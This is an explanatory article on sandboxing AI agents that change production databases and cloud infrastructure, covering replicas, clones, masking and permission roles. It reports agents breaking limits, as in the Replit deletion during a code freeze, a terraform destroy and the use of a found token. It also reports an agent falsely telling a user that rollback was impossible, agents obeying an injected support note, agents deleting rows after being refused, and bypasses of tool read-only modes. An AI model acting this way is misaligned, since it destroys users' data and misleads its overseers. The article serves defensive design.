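# Sandboxes for AI agents that change production infrastructure: clones, read-only replicas and masked data

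## Why agents are given copies of production

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by issuing commands and reading the results, with little or no human action between steps. Companies now let agents work on production, the live system that real users and their data depend on. An agent may restructure a database, resize a server or change a cloud setting, and a mistake there affects customers immediately. Engineers have long handled the same risk in their own work by trying changes on a copy first, and a sandbox lets an agent do the same. The agent can change the copy and has some way of seeing the original, but it cannot alter the original until someone has looked at the result.

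### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit is a service that builds and hosts applications from plain-language requests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app there with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a ban on all changes. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, a news report that draws on Lemkin's screenshots, the project file replit.md also contained instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. The agent still ran `npm run db:push`. Scripts of that name usually alter a database's tables to match the code's description of them. By SaaStr's count, the production database lost 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

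Lemkin also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, though accounts differ on what the warnings were about. SaaStr links them to the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him about the warnings just after describing a 4,000-record database of fictional people that the agent had created.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. This was false, and on July 19 he wrote that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the feature. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. The data still existed because Replit's databases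 then ran on Neon, a Postgres hosting service that kept a history of all changes, typically for up to seven days. The agent explained the deletion by writing that it had "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database, but this deserves the same caution, because the agent was wrong about the rollback and no other evidence for the motive has come out.

The loss was smaller than the headlines suggested, since heise notes that the app was a demo, though it contained real data. The set-up still had a serious fault. Preview, testing and production all used one database, so an agent working on an unfinished feature could alter live records with a single command. Fortune (2025) reported that Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", and Replit began to give each app separate databases for development and production. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*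 describes the first version, in which the agent's changes went to the development database and developers moved them to production themselves.

Replit's current documentation describes stricter limits. The agent cannot modify the production database. It edits the development database and can view live data only through a read-only copy, and schema changes reach production when the user publishes the app. According to a second Replit page, rolling back to one of the agent's checkpoints restores the code and the development database but not production, which has its own point-in-time recovery. Masad also promised a planning-only mode. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

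### Instructions and enforced limits

Lemkin's orders were clear, but they failed because they were only text in a prompt. The model reads such text along with the task, the conversation so far and the output of earlier commands, all of which affect the next command it writes. Training makes the model likely to obey, but nothing between the model and the database compares its commands with the instruction. The database server runs any statement that the connected account has permission to run. On Replit in July 2025, the agent's account had the permission it needed, and the server had no record of a freeze.

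The system that receives a command applies any enforced limit. If the agent's account is read-only, the server rejects an attempted deletion with an error, whatever text led the model to attempt it.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares the Replit case with two deletions in 2026, at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS. In all three, instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data. The researchers also ran agents against a test shop to see what determines the damage. In one task the agent only had to summarise recent support notes, but one note told automated assistants to delete every cancelled order first and not to mention it. On PostgreSQL the agents saw that note in 51 of 72 trials and obeyed it in 43% of those. So anything else the agent reads can compete with the operator's instruction. The models were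 small (8 to 12 billion parameters), and the researchers make a database tool. Larger commercial agents may well resist such a note more often, but the server will still run the deletion if one of them issues it.

A limit also has to cover the harm itself, which is easy to get wrong. Kaya and colleagues removed the permission to empty or drop whole tables, then asked agents to free disk space. In 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL, agents were refused and then deleted rows from the same table, which the account still had permission to do.

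### How often agents damage live systems

Nobody knows the rate, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing goes wrong. What exists is a handful of catalogues.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for the data-security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. Halamish and Tokarev gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, using incident databases, safety research, the security press and community threads. They used a language model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the result by hand. The largest group is deletion of data or code, with 65 cases. The three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither the 188 cases nor the wider total of 344 verified cases, and the article does not explain the difference. The catalogue covers much more than databases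 and servers, including stalled robotaxis and trading losses.

Even an accurate count of incidents would not show how often they happen per task. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, which they connect with the wide adoption of coding agents. If use grew faster than accidents, the risk per task fell even as the count rose. They also think companies keep many incidents quiet and that they are seeing only a fraction of them.

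*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about this. Its registry holds 487 records. Of the 92 that were failures without an adversary, 87 did real harm, but harmless failures are rarely written up, so this share doesn't show how often failures cause harm. Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate a failure rate, and they show that the proportion of harmful records depends heavily on who publishes them. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, and leaving out the ten most prolific sources raises the share to 40%.

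*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 547 incidents involving coding agents. It rates nearly 60% of them as high or critical in severity, and 31.1% involved data loss. These figures are subject to the same selection effect, and some of the losses were of code rather than production data. In one case, an assistant deleted 3,421 lines of working code over eight hours.

Unlike the catalogues, Kaya and colleagues report a rate. With the default superuser account on PostgreSQL, their agents permanently destroyed protected rows in 59 of 432 trials, about 14%. In 38 of those 59 trials, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. In the other 21, about 5% of all trials, the agents damaged original rows. But Kaya and colleagues built most of the tasks around a hazard, so neither source shows how often agents destroy data in ordinary work. The catalogues do establish that agents have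 destroyed live data many times without any attacker, which is probably enough for deciding whether to set up a sandbox.

### A shop with 400 million orders

A hypothetical online shop has a 1 TB Postgres database. Its orders table has 400 million rows, and customers add new ones all day. The shop wants to know which region each order went to, so it asks an agent to add a `delivery_region` column and fill it in from the postcode in each order's delivery address. Every order must end up with a value.

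Production is the database that the checkout writes to. The shop also keeps staging, a standing test environment meant to resemble production, where staff try out new versions of the site. Its database is small and holds a few thousand made-up orders. Staging is a poor place to test this job. At an assumed 10,000 rows a second, the fill takes less than a second on staging and about eleven hours on production, where customers keep placing orders throughout. The made-up orders also all have valid postcodes. If a few real orders from years ago have none, the fill leaves gaps, and the last step, which makes the column compulsory, fails.

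Agents also mistake production for a test environment. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 an agent took production for the test database, and backups restored only part of the data. Kaya and colleagues saw the same mistake on Valkey, a key-value store, where 23 commands meant to empty staging emptied production instead. In their set-up, every new connection started in the production database, and the agents had not switched to staging.

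The agent will write the change as a migration, a script that takes a database's structure, and sometimes its contents, from one version to the next. Its first line might be:

`ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN delivery_region text;`

To run the script, the agent needs a credential, which is anything that proves to a system who is connecting. For a database, this is often a connection string, a single line containing the user name, password and server address. Replit tells its users never to paste their connection strings into a chat. A password works for anyone who has it, so the server cannot distinguish an agent from the checkout program.

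The shop rents its database server from a cloud provider and manages it with infrastructure as code, which means that files state which servers, networks and databases should exist. A tool such as Terraform reads the files and works out the changes to make. If the new column needs more room, the agent can change the disk size in the file from 2 TB to 3 TB, and Terraform sends the request to the provider. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) explains that Terraform, command-line tools and web portals all call the same provider interfaces, known as the control plane, to create, read, update and destroy resources. A control-plane call can remove the server that the database runs on, whereas `DELETE FROM orders` removes only rows in the database.

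A small edit can destroy a production resource. Yang and colleagues give the example of switching a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that the provider may take back. The edit changes one attribute in the file, but Terraform applies it by destroying the machine and building another. At DataTalks.Club, in February 2026, an agent ran `terraform destroy` with an out-of-date state file, the record of which real resources Terraform manages. The command deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. Careful permissions inside the database would not have prevented this, because the command did not go through the database. Amazon's support staff restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot. At PocketOS, in April 2026, an agent deleted production storage with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

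### What a container around the agent adds

Many people picture a sandbox as a container, which separates a program's files and processes from the rest of the computer, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system. Both are useful. Halamish and Tokarev cite a user whose coding agent, left alone for about 40 minutes, deleted large parts of the Windows C: drive, including personal profiles and project files. Inside a virtual machine with no access to the real drive, the same commands would have ruined only a disposable virtual disk.

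The shop's database is on another machine, though. From inside its container, the agent opens a network connection, presents the password and sends `DROP TABLE orders`, and the server deletes the table. Rebuilding the container doesn't restore the table, because the change was made on the server. The agents that Kaya and colleagues tested were more restricted than most containers would make them. They had no shell and only three tools, but they still lost data through the one that sent statements to the database. A container protects a remote database only if it blocks the network route to the database or never contains a working production password.

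### Four aids and the question each one answers

An agent still has to learn about production somehow, and to try things out. Four aids cover most of what the shop's agent needs.

| Aid | Question | Use in the shop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only replica: a second database server that follows production and accepts no writes | What is the live state? | Count the orders that have no postcode | What the migration would do |
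| Clone: a separate, writable copy made from the state of production at one moment | What would this change do to the data? | Run the whole migration, time it and look for gaps | How it behaves while customers are ordering |
| Emulator, which imitates a cloud provider's interfaces, or a second cloud account with real services | Would this infrastructure change work? | Enlarge the disk and see whether Terraform replaces the server | What happens to the 400 million rows |
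| Masking: replacing personal data with altered or invented values | Who may see the data? | Hide names and addresses from the agent | Whether the change is correct |

Replit now offers both a read-only replica and a temporary copy of production. Its agent reads live data through the replica, and before publishing, a user can open the copy with the database changes already applied. The replica can't be used to test those changes because it rejects the statements that make them. The copy starts going out of date as soon as it is made. Duplicating a terabyte database in full for every attempt would also be slow and expensive, so many vendors use copy-on-write cloning, which stores only the data that changes.

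Masking is applied to clones and replicas because a copy of production contains every customer's address unless something removes it. Upsun, a hosting company, lets its customers set masking rules that run whenever it clones data into a test environment. It also issues access tokens that let an agent write to its clone but not to production. How much the rules mask directly affects the shop's test. If they replace each postcode with a random one, the agent never sees where customers live, but the regions it fills in on the clone are wrong, and old orders that had no postcode may now have one.

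## Read-only access to the live system

Before the shop's agent writes its migration, it needs to check real orders to see how many have no postcode and whether old orders follow the same format as new ones. A read-only replica is the usual way to provide this access.

### How a replica follows production

Postgres appends a description of each change to the write-ahead log, an ordered record on disk, before it alters the data files. If the server crashes in between, it replays the log when it restarts to restore the correct state. A replica is a server that stays in this recovery mode, replaying the log it receives from another machine.

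The replica starts from a full copy of production's files. After that, as PostgreSQL's *Log-Shipping Standby Servers* explains, each new order reaches it in steps:

1. The checkout inserts a row and commits. Production writes the insert and then a commit record to its log.
2. A process on production sends these records over the network as production generates them.
3. A process on the replica receives them and saves them to the replica's disk.
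4. Another process replays them in order, which makes the same changes to the replica's data files.
5. Once that process has replayed the commit record, new queries on the replica see the order.

By default, production doesn't wait for the replica, which typically lags by less than a second if it is powerful enough to keep up.

The replica rejects writes because of the same design. According to *Hot Standby*, PostgreSQL's documentation page on querying a replica, a transaction that changes data needs a transaction ID and has to write to the log. A transaction on a replica never gets such an ID and can't write to the log. So `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN delivery_region text;` fails, as does any `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE`. The agent also can't do some harmless work, such as storing intermediate results in a temporary table or building an index on the replica to speed up its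 count.

### When the replica falls behind

Suppose the fill and the checkout together write 30 MB of log a second on production, while the replica can replay only 20 MB a second. After ten minutes, production has written 18,000 MB and the replica has replayed 12,000 MB. Production reached 12,000 MB after 400 seconds, so the replica shows the database as it was 200 seconds ago. In general, if production writes *w* MB a second and the replica replays *r*, the replica is *t* × (1 − *r*/*w*) seconds behind after *t* seconds. At these rates, it would be more than three and a half hours behind by the end of the eleven-hour fill.

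A query result doesn't show how old its data is. If the fill commits in batches and covers 10,000 rows a second, an agent checking progress on the replica still sees 2 million rows as empty after production has filled them. It may conclude that the job has stalled and start it again, which produces still more log. It may also report that every order has a postcode when a customer placed one without a postcode two minutes ago.

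Even a tiny lag could convince an agent that its last command had failed if it checks the change immediately. In *Read your own writes, off the primary*, Marek (2026) inserted a row on one server and immediately read it from a replica, 1,000 times. The read missed the row 992 times, although both servers ran on the same computer. With a 50-millisecond pause before the read, it missed none. A lag that short hardly affects a count over 400 million orders.

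The agent can ask the replica for its lag with a query that PostgresAI's *How to determine the replication lag* recommends:

`SELECT now() - pg_last_xact_replay_timestamp();`

The result is the time since production committed the last transaction that the replica has replayed, about 200 seconds in the example. A replica that has just started and replayed nothing returns an empty result, so an empty result doesn't mean zero lag. The figure also rises when no orders come in, even though the replica is fully up to date.

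Production has a more detailed view, `pg_stat_replication`, which reports the replica's position in the log as well as its delay in time. Subtracting the replayed position from production's current one gives the backlog, 6,000 MB in the example. The received position would be misleading here, because the replica may have received nearly all of the log and still have 6,000 MB to replay. The time column, `replay_lag`, shows how long recent changes took to become visible, and the PostgreSQL documentation warns against reading it as a forecast of how long the replica will take to catch up. If production stopped writing, the replica would need 300 seconds to clear its backlog, not 200. On older servers, the reported times could also stop advancing while replay was stuck, a problem Fujii (2025) corrected in *Fix lag columns in pg_stat_replication not advancing when replay LSN stalls*. The backlog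 in megabytes is the better figure to check on a server without that fix.

Since November 19, when PostgreSQL (2026) released version 19, an agent can also wait for the replica to catch up to a known point before querying it. After the migration commits, the program that ran it notes production's log position and passes it to the agent. The agent sends `WAIT FOR LSN` with that position to the replica and runs its query only after the wait succeeds. In Marek's test, on a beta version, this removed all the stale reads and raised the median response time from 1.8 to 2.8 milliseconds. Imseih (2026), in *Improve WAIT FOR read-your-writes consistency doc*, points out that if the program noted the position before the change committed, a successful wait doesn't guarantee that the agent will see the change.

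By default the command waits forever, so the agent should set a timeout. PostgreSQL's *WAIT* (2026) also describes an option that returns a timeout as a status instead of an error. An agent is better off without this option, because an error stops its work, but it could overlook a status and query old data. The feature is new, and Augustine (2026) mentions in *Stop Fighting Synchronous Replication* finding two bugs in version 19.0 while writing about it.

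### Four ways to refuse writes

A replica is one of several ways to make access read-only. They differ most in who is able to switch the limit off.

| Limit | Who could lift it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical replica | An administrator or failover software that turns it into the new production server | Functions that write to other databases or act outside Postgres |
| Database role without write rights | A superuser, or the owner of the tables | Functions that run with their owner's rights, and outside effects |
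| Read-only session setting | The session itself, and therefore the agent | Temporary tables and outside effects |
| Filter in the tool that connects the agent | Anyone whose statement the filter misjudges | Connections that don't go through the tool |

The replica's block on writes is the hardest to get around from inside a query, but it ends if the replica takes over from a failed production server. Sessions stay connected during the switch and can write afterwards. An agent that was counting postcodes would then be connected to the new production database, and only its role's permissions would limit what it could do there.

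A replica also can't stop a function from acting elsewhere. The PostgreSQL documentation mentions `dblink`, an extension that lets a query write to a remote database, and functions in general programming languages that act outside the database. Suppose the shop has a Python function, `resend_invoice`, that calls its email service and changes no rows. Postgres treats `SELECT resend_invoice(id) FROM orders` as a read, so the replica would run it and start sending 400 million emails.

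A role is a database account with its own permissions. The shop's administrator can create one called `agent_reader` and give it only what the job needs:

`GRANT SELECT (id, delivery_postcode) ON orders TO agent_reader;`

The server checks this on every statement, on production as well as on a replica. Functions are again the main gap. A developer can mark a function to run with its owner's rights, so a role that can't delete orders may still be able to call a function that does. By default, Postgres lets every role call a newly created function, so the administrator has to revoke that right for such functions.

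Some ready-made roles grant more access than their names suggest. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* lists `pg_read_all_data`, which can read every table, and `pg_read_server_files`, which can read any file that the database server can reach. The second role bypasses the database's permission checks, and the documentation warns that someone could use it to gain superuser-level access.

The session setting is much weaker. An administrator can make read-only transactions the default for an account, and Postgres then refuses ordinary writes. But PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* explains that a session can override its default for any single transaction. The setting helps prevent mistakes, such as an agent running a migration in the wrong window. It does little to stop an agent that reads the error and looks for a way around it, as some did in the trials by Kaya and colleagues.

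### Filters in the connecting tool

Many agents reach a database through a small program that offers them a tool such as "run this query". These programs often follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Many have a read-only mode that inspects each statement before passing it to the database.

Several of these modes have failed. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how its researchers bypassed the read-only limit in Anthropic's reference Postgres tool and could then run any SQL statement. Anthropic had retired the tool in July 2025, but a month later people were still downloading the package 21,000 times a week. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59333 Detail* records a similar fault in mcp-database-server. In September 2026, *CVE-2026-85620*, an entry in OSV's catalogue of open-source vulnerabilities,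 gave a severity of 9.2 out of 10 to a flaw in Postgres MCP Pro's restricted mode that let an attacker read files on the server.

That month Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disclosed faults in its MySQL and Postgres tools. *CVE-2026-85788* (2026), AWS's notice about the MySQL tool, describes the read-only mode as a "best-effort safeguard" and identifies the database user's permissions as the real boundary. For the Postgres tool, AWS recommends a dedicated role with only the privileges it needs, so that the limit holds whatever SQL the tool receives.

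The advice makes sense because a filter has to predict from a statement's text what the server will do, and Postgres accepts so many kinds of statement and function that the filter's author can easily miss one. The server checks permissions after it has parsed the statement and identified the tables involved. So a filter is worth having for its early, readable error messages, but the shop should choose the role as if the filter weren't there. The safest of these arrangements is a replica that the agent reaches through `agent_reader`. The replica rejects GRANT commands, so the administrator creates the role on production, and it reaches the replica through the log. The role then exists on both servers, so production should refuse its connections.

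### What reading costs

When Postgres updates a row, it writes a new version and keeps the old one for queries that began earlier. A clean-up job called vacuum later removes the versions that no query on production needs. By default, vacuum doesn't account for queries on the replica, so it may remove versions that the agent's twenty-minute count there still needs.

When the record of that removal arrives, the replica can delay replaying it or cancel the count. By default, it delays for up to 30 seconds, as Marek notes, then cancels the query. During the delay, everyone else on the replica also sees increasingly out-of-date data. The 30 seconds start when the log data arrives, so a replica with minutes of unreplayed log cancels the agent's query without waiting. The migration itself can also cause a delay or cancellation, because `ALTER TABLE orders` takes an exclusive lock on production,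 and replaying that lock conflicts with any query reading the orders table on the replica.

The `hot_standby_feedback` setting prevents the clean-up conflicts. The replica reports which old row versions its queries still need, and production keeps them. Production's tables therefore grow with dead rows. During the fill, which replaces 10,000 row versions a second, an hour-long query would delay the clean-up of 36 million old versions. The PostgreSQL documentation notes that this is no worse than running the query directly on production.

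A replica that stops can do more damage than a slow one. Many administrators set up a replication slot, which makes production keep its log until the replica has received it. If the replica goes down during the fill, the retained log grows by 30 MB every second. The shop's database occupies 1 TB of a 2 TB disk, so if the log is on that disk, the disk fills in a little over nine hours. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the `max_slot_wal_keep_size` setting limits how much log a slot can retain. With a limit, a replica that is down too long may need rebuilding, but the checkout keeps running.

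Heavy reading also slows down other users and the replay of the log. In Marek's illustrative figures, a replica with no readers lagged by 5 milliseconds, and one with 48 clients by more than a second. An agent can make this worse by retrying a cancelled count, which starts the whole scan again. A time limit on each statement helps, as does giving the agent a separate replica, so that its queries don't compete with the shop staff's. That replica can take its log from an existing one, so production doesn't have to send a second stream, but feedback about old row versions would still reach production.

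### What the agent picks up by reading

A read-only agent can still expose the data it reads. It sends query results to the model, which often runs on another company's servers, and copies may remain in logs. Granting `agent_reader` access to only two columns keeps most personal data away from the agent, and masking can protect any sensitive column it still needs.

Databases also hold secrets. Postgres keeps scrambled versions of its users' passwords in a system table that superusers can read, and the shop's tables may contain keys for its payment provider. The account that the replica uses to fetch the log can't change data on production, but the PostgreSQL documentation warns that it is easy to extract privileged information from the log stream, so the agent should never have that account's password.

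Some of the text in a database comes from strangers. A customer can put instructions to an AI agent in a delivery note, like those in the support note planted in the trials by Kaya and colleagues. A read-only role would have blocked the deletion requested in that support note, but the agent would still have had the instruction in its context and access to its other tools. An agent that can also send email or change cloud settings could do harm with those tools by following such a note.

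Attackers can also target the tool that connects the agent to the database. AWS found another flaw in its Postgres tool that let an attacker plant a SQL statement in content the tool later processed for a legitimate user, even in the default read-only mode. The flaw affected only installations whose database account was a superuser or could run programs on the server. For the postcode count, the shop can remove most of this risk by denying the role access to free-text columns and giving the agent no other tools.

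### Read-only roles in the control plane

The shop has to use a role to limit its agent's access to the control plane, because the control plane has no replica and reads and writes go to the same provider interfaces. Cloud providers attach a permission to each kind of call, and a read-only role allows calls that list or describe resources and refuses those that create, alter or delete them. Azure has a built-in role called Reader, Google Cloud has Viewer, and AWS offers the policies ReadOnlyAccess and ViewOnlyAccess. With one of these, the shop's agent could look up the size of the database disk and check that backups run, but a request to enlarge the disk would return an error. Anyone who can edit roles in the account can remove the limit, so the agent's role must not include that permission.

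Read-only cloud roles can reveal more than settings. ReadOnlyAccess also lets its holder read files in Amazon's S3 storage service. If the shop keeps a database backup there, the agent may be able to download every customer's address without connecting to the database, unless a separate rule or encryption key blocks it. ViewOnlyAccess is narrower and mostly lists what exists. Descriptions of resources can be sensitive too, because developers leave passwords in start-up scripts and environment variables, and those passwords work regardless of what the agent's cloud role allows.

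A role that covers the whole account also shows the agent much that is unrelated to its task. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* that this exposes data and also misleads agents, since an agent may take another team's failure or half-finished change for part of its own problem. They are building CloudWeaver, a layer in front of the provider's interfaces. It keeps a graph of all resources and their dependencies, shows each agent session only the relevant part, and checks each request before forwarding it. The design is at an early stage, with preliminary results on a typical set of Azure calls. A team can get part of the benefit today by granting the read-only role on one project or resource group instead of the whole account.

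AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all now offer agents for operating and troubleshooting cloud systems, as Li and colleagues note. Operators can keep such an agent from making changes on its own by requiring it to ask for approval first or by denying it permission to make them. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent offered both controls while it was in preview in 2025. Users chose between a review mode, in which the agent proposed an action and waited for consent, and an autonomous mode. They separately chose whether to give it read-only or broader permissions. Limiting permissions is the stronger control because the cloud provider then refuses changes the agent attempts. When an agent in review mode has broad permissions, only the product's own code makes it wait, much like the read-only mode of a database tool.

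The separation leaves time for the resource to change before the approved action runs. Li and colleagues describe one agent that tries to destroy a virtual machine while another is replacing it. The second agent deletes the old machine first, so the first agent's request fails. The first agent keeps retrying until the replacement exists, and then destroys the replacement. An agent with an approved change should therefore read the resource again just before acting, to check that it is still the one the agent investigated.

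## How copy-on-write database clones work

The replica rejects writes, so the shop's agent needs a writable copy to try the migration. Running the migration on production inside a transaction and rolling it back would block the checkout from using the orders table during the eleven-hour fill, because `ALTER TABLE orders` holds an exclusive lock until the transaction ends. Long transactions also delay the clean-up of old row versions and can't keep several alternative results side by side, according to *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of databases that offer cloning.

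A full copy avoids the lock, but it is slow. boringSQL, a blog about Postgres, took 67 seconds to copy a 6 GB database on fairly slow storage. At that speed, copying the shop's 1 TB would take about three hours, and each attempt would use another terabyte of disk. Copy-on-write cloning avoids most of that time and disk use.

### One write and one read

A storage system divides a disk into blocks and keeps a table of pointers to the blocks that hold a database. A new clone gets its own table, whose pointers at first lead to the same blocks as its parent's. ZFS, a file system that many cloning tools use, arranges the table as a tree. A new clone needs only a pointer to the top of the tree, so cloning a 1 TB database takes about as long as cloning a 1 GB one.

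AWS's *Cloning a volume for an Amazon Aurora DB cluster* illustrates the method with a database of four pages. A page is the unit in which a database reads and writes its files, 8 KB in Postgres. Production and the clone both point to pages 1, 2, 3 and 4. Suppose the agent now changes an order on page 4 of the clone:

1. The clone's database server changes the page in memory and sends the new version to storage.
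2. The storage system can't overwrite the old page 4, because production still uses it, so it writes the new version to a free place on the disk.
3. It changes the clone's pointer for page 4 to the new place and leaves production's pointer alone.

If a write covers only part of a block, the system first has to copy the rest of the block, which explains the name "copy-on-write".

When the agent reads page 4 on the clone, the pointer leads to the new version, while the pointer for page 2 leads to the page that production also uses. Some systems keep a list of only the blocks the clone has changed. A read checks that list first and, if the block isn't there, uses the parent's data as it stood at the snapshot.

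Production's writes also take up extra storage, even if the agent never uses the clone. If a customer changes an order on page 1, Aurora writes a new page 1 for production and keeps the old one for the clone. The two databases now occupy six pages, compared with four at the start and eight for two full copies. In general, the extra storage is at most one block for each block that the parent has changed since the snapshot, plus one for each block that the clone has changed. A block that one side changes a hundred times counts once, unless someone takes further snapshots in between.

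### Sharing blocks underneath the database

The simplest design leaves the database software unmodified. Postgres reads and writes its files as usual, and the file system or disk below it does the sharing. DBLab Engine, an open-source tool from PostgresAI, works this way. It can use ZFS or LVM2, a Linux disk manager, and *DBLab Engine*, the product's overview page, describes dozens of clones running on one mid-sized machine. With ZFS, the shop would use it as follows:

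1. DBLab copies production once to its own machine. In what it calls physical mode, it then keeps that copy up to date.
2. It takes a ZFS snapshot of the copy.
3. When the agent asks for a clone, ZFS creates a writable file system from the snapshot, and DBLab starts a separate Postgres server on it.
4. The agent connects to that server and runs the migration, while ZFS stores only the blocks that change.
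5. If the migration fails, the agent resets the clone to the snapshot and tries again.

The clone's parent here is DBLab's copy of the production database, so the agent's work never touches production's disk. Tsechoev says in *DBLab 4.0* that creating a clone takes under two seconds for a database of any size, but also reports that it took 30 seconds when 15 people were using a 10 TB database.

Hosting companies share blocks over a network so that a clone's database server can run on a different machine from its parent's. Xata serves ZFS volumes through NVMe-oF, a protocol that lets a computer use a remote disk almost as if it were local. Xata aimed to fit more than 100,000 volumes on each storage machine, with inactive databases using only disk space.

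Tiger Data, another Postgres host, built its own system, Fluid Storage, which Freedman (2025) describes in *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation*. Postgres uses it like an ordinary disk. Proxy machines receive the requests from Postgres, keep track of which blocks belong to each snapshot and clone, and forward the requests to machines that store replicated 4 KB blocks. A read typically takes about a millisecond and a write under five. Ang and colleagues point out that in such systems, starting a new database server for each clone takes far more resources than sharing the blocks.

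Aurora, Amazon's own database service, also shares data in its storage layer. Two details of its cloning could catch out an agent:

- The command that creates a clone, `restore-db-cluster-to-point-in-time`, can also restore a database in full. It makes a clone only if the agent adds `--restore-type copy-on-write`. The result is storage without a database server, which takes a second command to create.
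- A database can have up to 15 copy-on-write clones, and Aurora makes the next one as a full copy. AWS's documentation still gives this limit, and Neon's *What Postgres databases are designed for AI coding agents*, which compares Neon with its competitors, confirmed it on September 23, 2026. An agent that creates a clone for each attempt and never deletes any would get a slow copy with a terabyte of its own storage on the sixteenth attempt.

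### Cloning files with PostgreSQL 18

Postgres can also create a new database from an existing one by copying its files. Version 18 added a setting, `file_copy_method`, which Munro (2025), in *Introduce file_copy_method setting*, describes. With the value `clone`, Postgres asks the operating system to copy each file and leaves it free to share the blocks. The administrator then runs a command like this:

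`CREATE DATABASE shop_test TEMPLATE shop STRATEGY = FILE_COPY;`

Postgres first performs a checkpoint, which writes all changed pages from memory to the data files. It then has the operating system clone the files and performs a second checkpoint. Cloning boringSQL's 6 GB database this way took 212 milliseconds. The command has to specify this strategy, because the default since version 15 copies every block through the write-ahead log.

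The file system must support shared blocks, as XFS and Apple's APFS do. The common Linux file system ext4 doesn't, so cloning there has to copy the data. Postgres reports the full size for both the original and the clone whether or not they share blocks, so boringSQL used the Linux tool `filefrag` to confirm that they did.

The method works poorly for a live shop. According to the PostgreSQL documentation, the command fails if any other session is connected to the source database, and new connections have to wait until the copy finishes. The version 19 release notes (PostgreSQL, 2026) mention a way to end background processes that would block such an operation, but nothing that would let customers stay connected. The checkpoints can also slow down the whole server, according to Arch Linux's copy of the Postgres manual page, *CREATE DATABASE*.

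A bigger problem is that the clone runs on the same database server as its parent and writes to the same log. If the agent ran its fill on a clone of production, the fill would compete with the checkout for the disk, and every replica would have to replay it. It's better to clone a restored copy of production on a separate machine, where disconnecting everyone does no harm. The command also doesn't copy database-level permissions and settings, such as a time limit on statements, so someone has to add them again. boringSQL notes that most managed database services don't give customers access to the file system, which rules the method out on their servers.

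### Rebuilding pages from the log

Neon, the Postgres hosting service that Replit used in July 2025, changed the storage below Postgres. Its database servers send their write-ahead log to a storage service, which uses the log to build any page as it stood at any position. Neon creates a clone without copying any pages, by recording the clone's parent and a log position and then starting a Postgres server for it.

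Suppose the agent's clone starts at log position 500. The storage service has a full version of page 4 from position 420, and production changed the page at positions 450, 480 and 530. When the agent reads page 4 on the clone, this happens:

1. The clone's server asks the storage service for the page.
2. The service looks for changes to the page in the clone's own log and finds none.
3. It falls through to production's history, ignoring everything after position 500.
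4. It takes the version from position 420, applies the changes from 450 and 480, and returns the result.

If the agent then changes the page, the service stores that change under the clone and applies it last on later reads. Production's change at 530 never appears on the clone. Ang and colleagues explain that this design can slow the first read of a page, which may have to wait for the network and for the service to replay a chain of changes.

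The stored history also lets users clone a database as it was at an earlier time. In Lakebase, a Databricks service with the same kind of storage, a user can start a clone from any moment within a set period (Pierce, *Database Branching in Postgres*). After a bad migration, the shop could open a clone from the minute before it and look up the old values. *Instantly Copy TB-Size Datasets* (Jain and Clark, 2025) presents a public demonstration in which visitors clone a 1,047 GB Neon database, change some records and restore the clone to its original state, all in less than a minute.

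Vendors call these clones branches, but they also use that word for copies without production data. According to Neon's comparison page, a preview branch at Supabase, a competitor, starts from the project's migrations and sample data, although one kind of branch, in public alpha, can copy production data. A branch of sample orders would test the shop's fill as poorly as staging would.

### Comparing and merging in Dolt

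Dolt is a database modelled on Git, the version-control system. It divides each table into pieces and names each piece by its hash, a short value computed from the contents. Nodes above these pieces list the pieces' hashes, higher nodes list the hashes of those nodes, and so on up to a single root. Each hash depends on everything below it, so the root's hash identifies the whole state of the database. A new clone is another pointer to an existing root.

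When the agent changes one order, Dolt writes a new piece with a new hash. The node above must list the new hash, so Dolt writes a new version of that node too, and of each node up to the root. In a four-level tree, one changed order produces four new nodes, and both versions share everything else.

The hashes also make comparison fast. Dolt starts at the roots of two versions and skips any part where the hashes match, because the contents must be identical. If a migration was supposed to change only 300 orders, the agent can quickly check that it changed nothing else. For the shop's fill, which changes every order, Dolt would have to go through the whole table. To merge two versions, Dolt compares each of them with their common ancestor and combines the changes. Among the systems in BranchBench, only Dolt has comparing and merging fully built in. A block-level system can identify which blocks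 differ, but it can't determine whether a block differs because an order changed or because Postgres moved a row.

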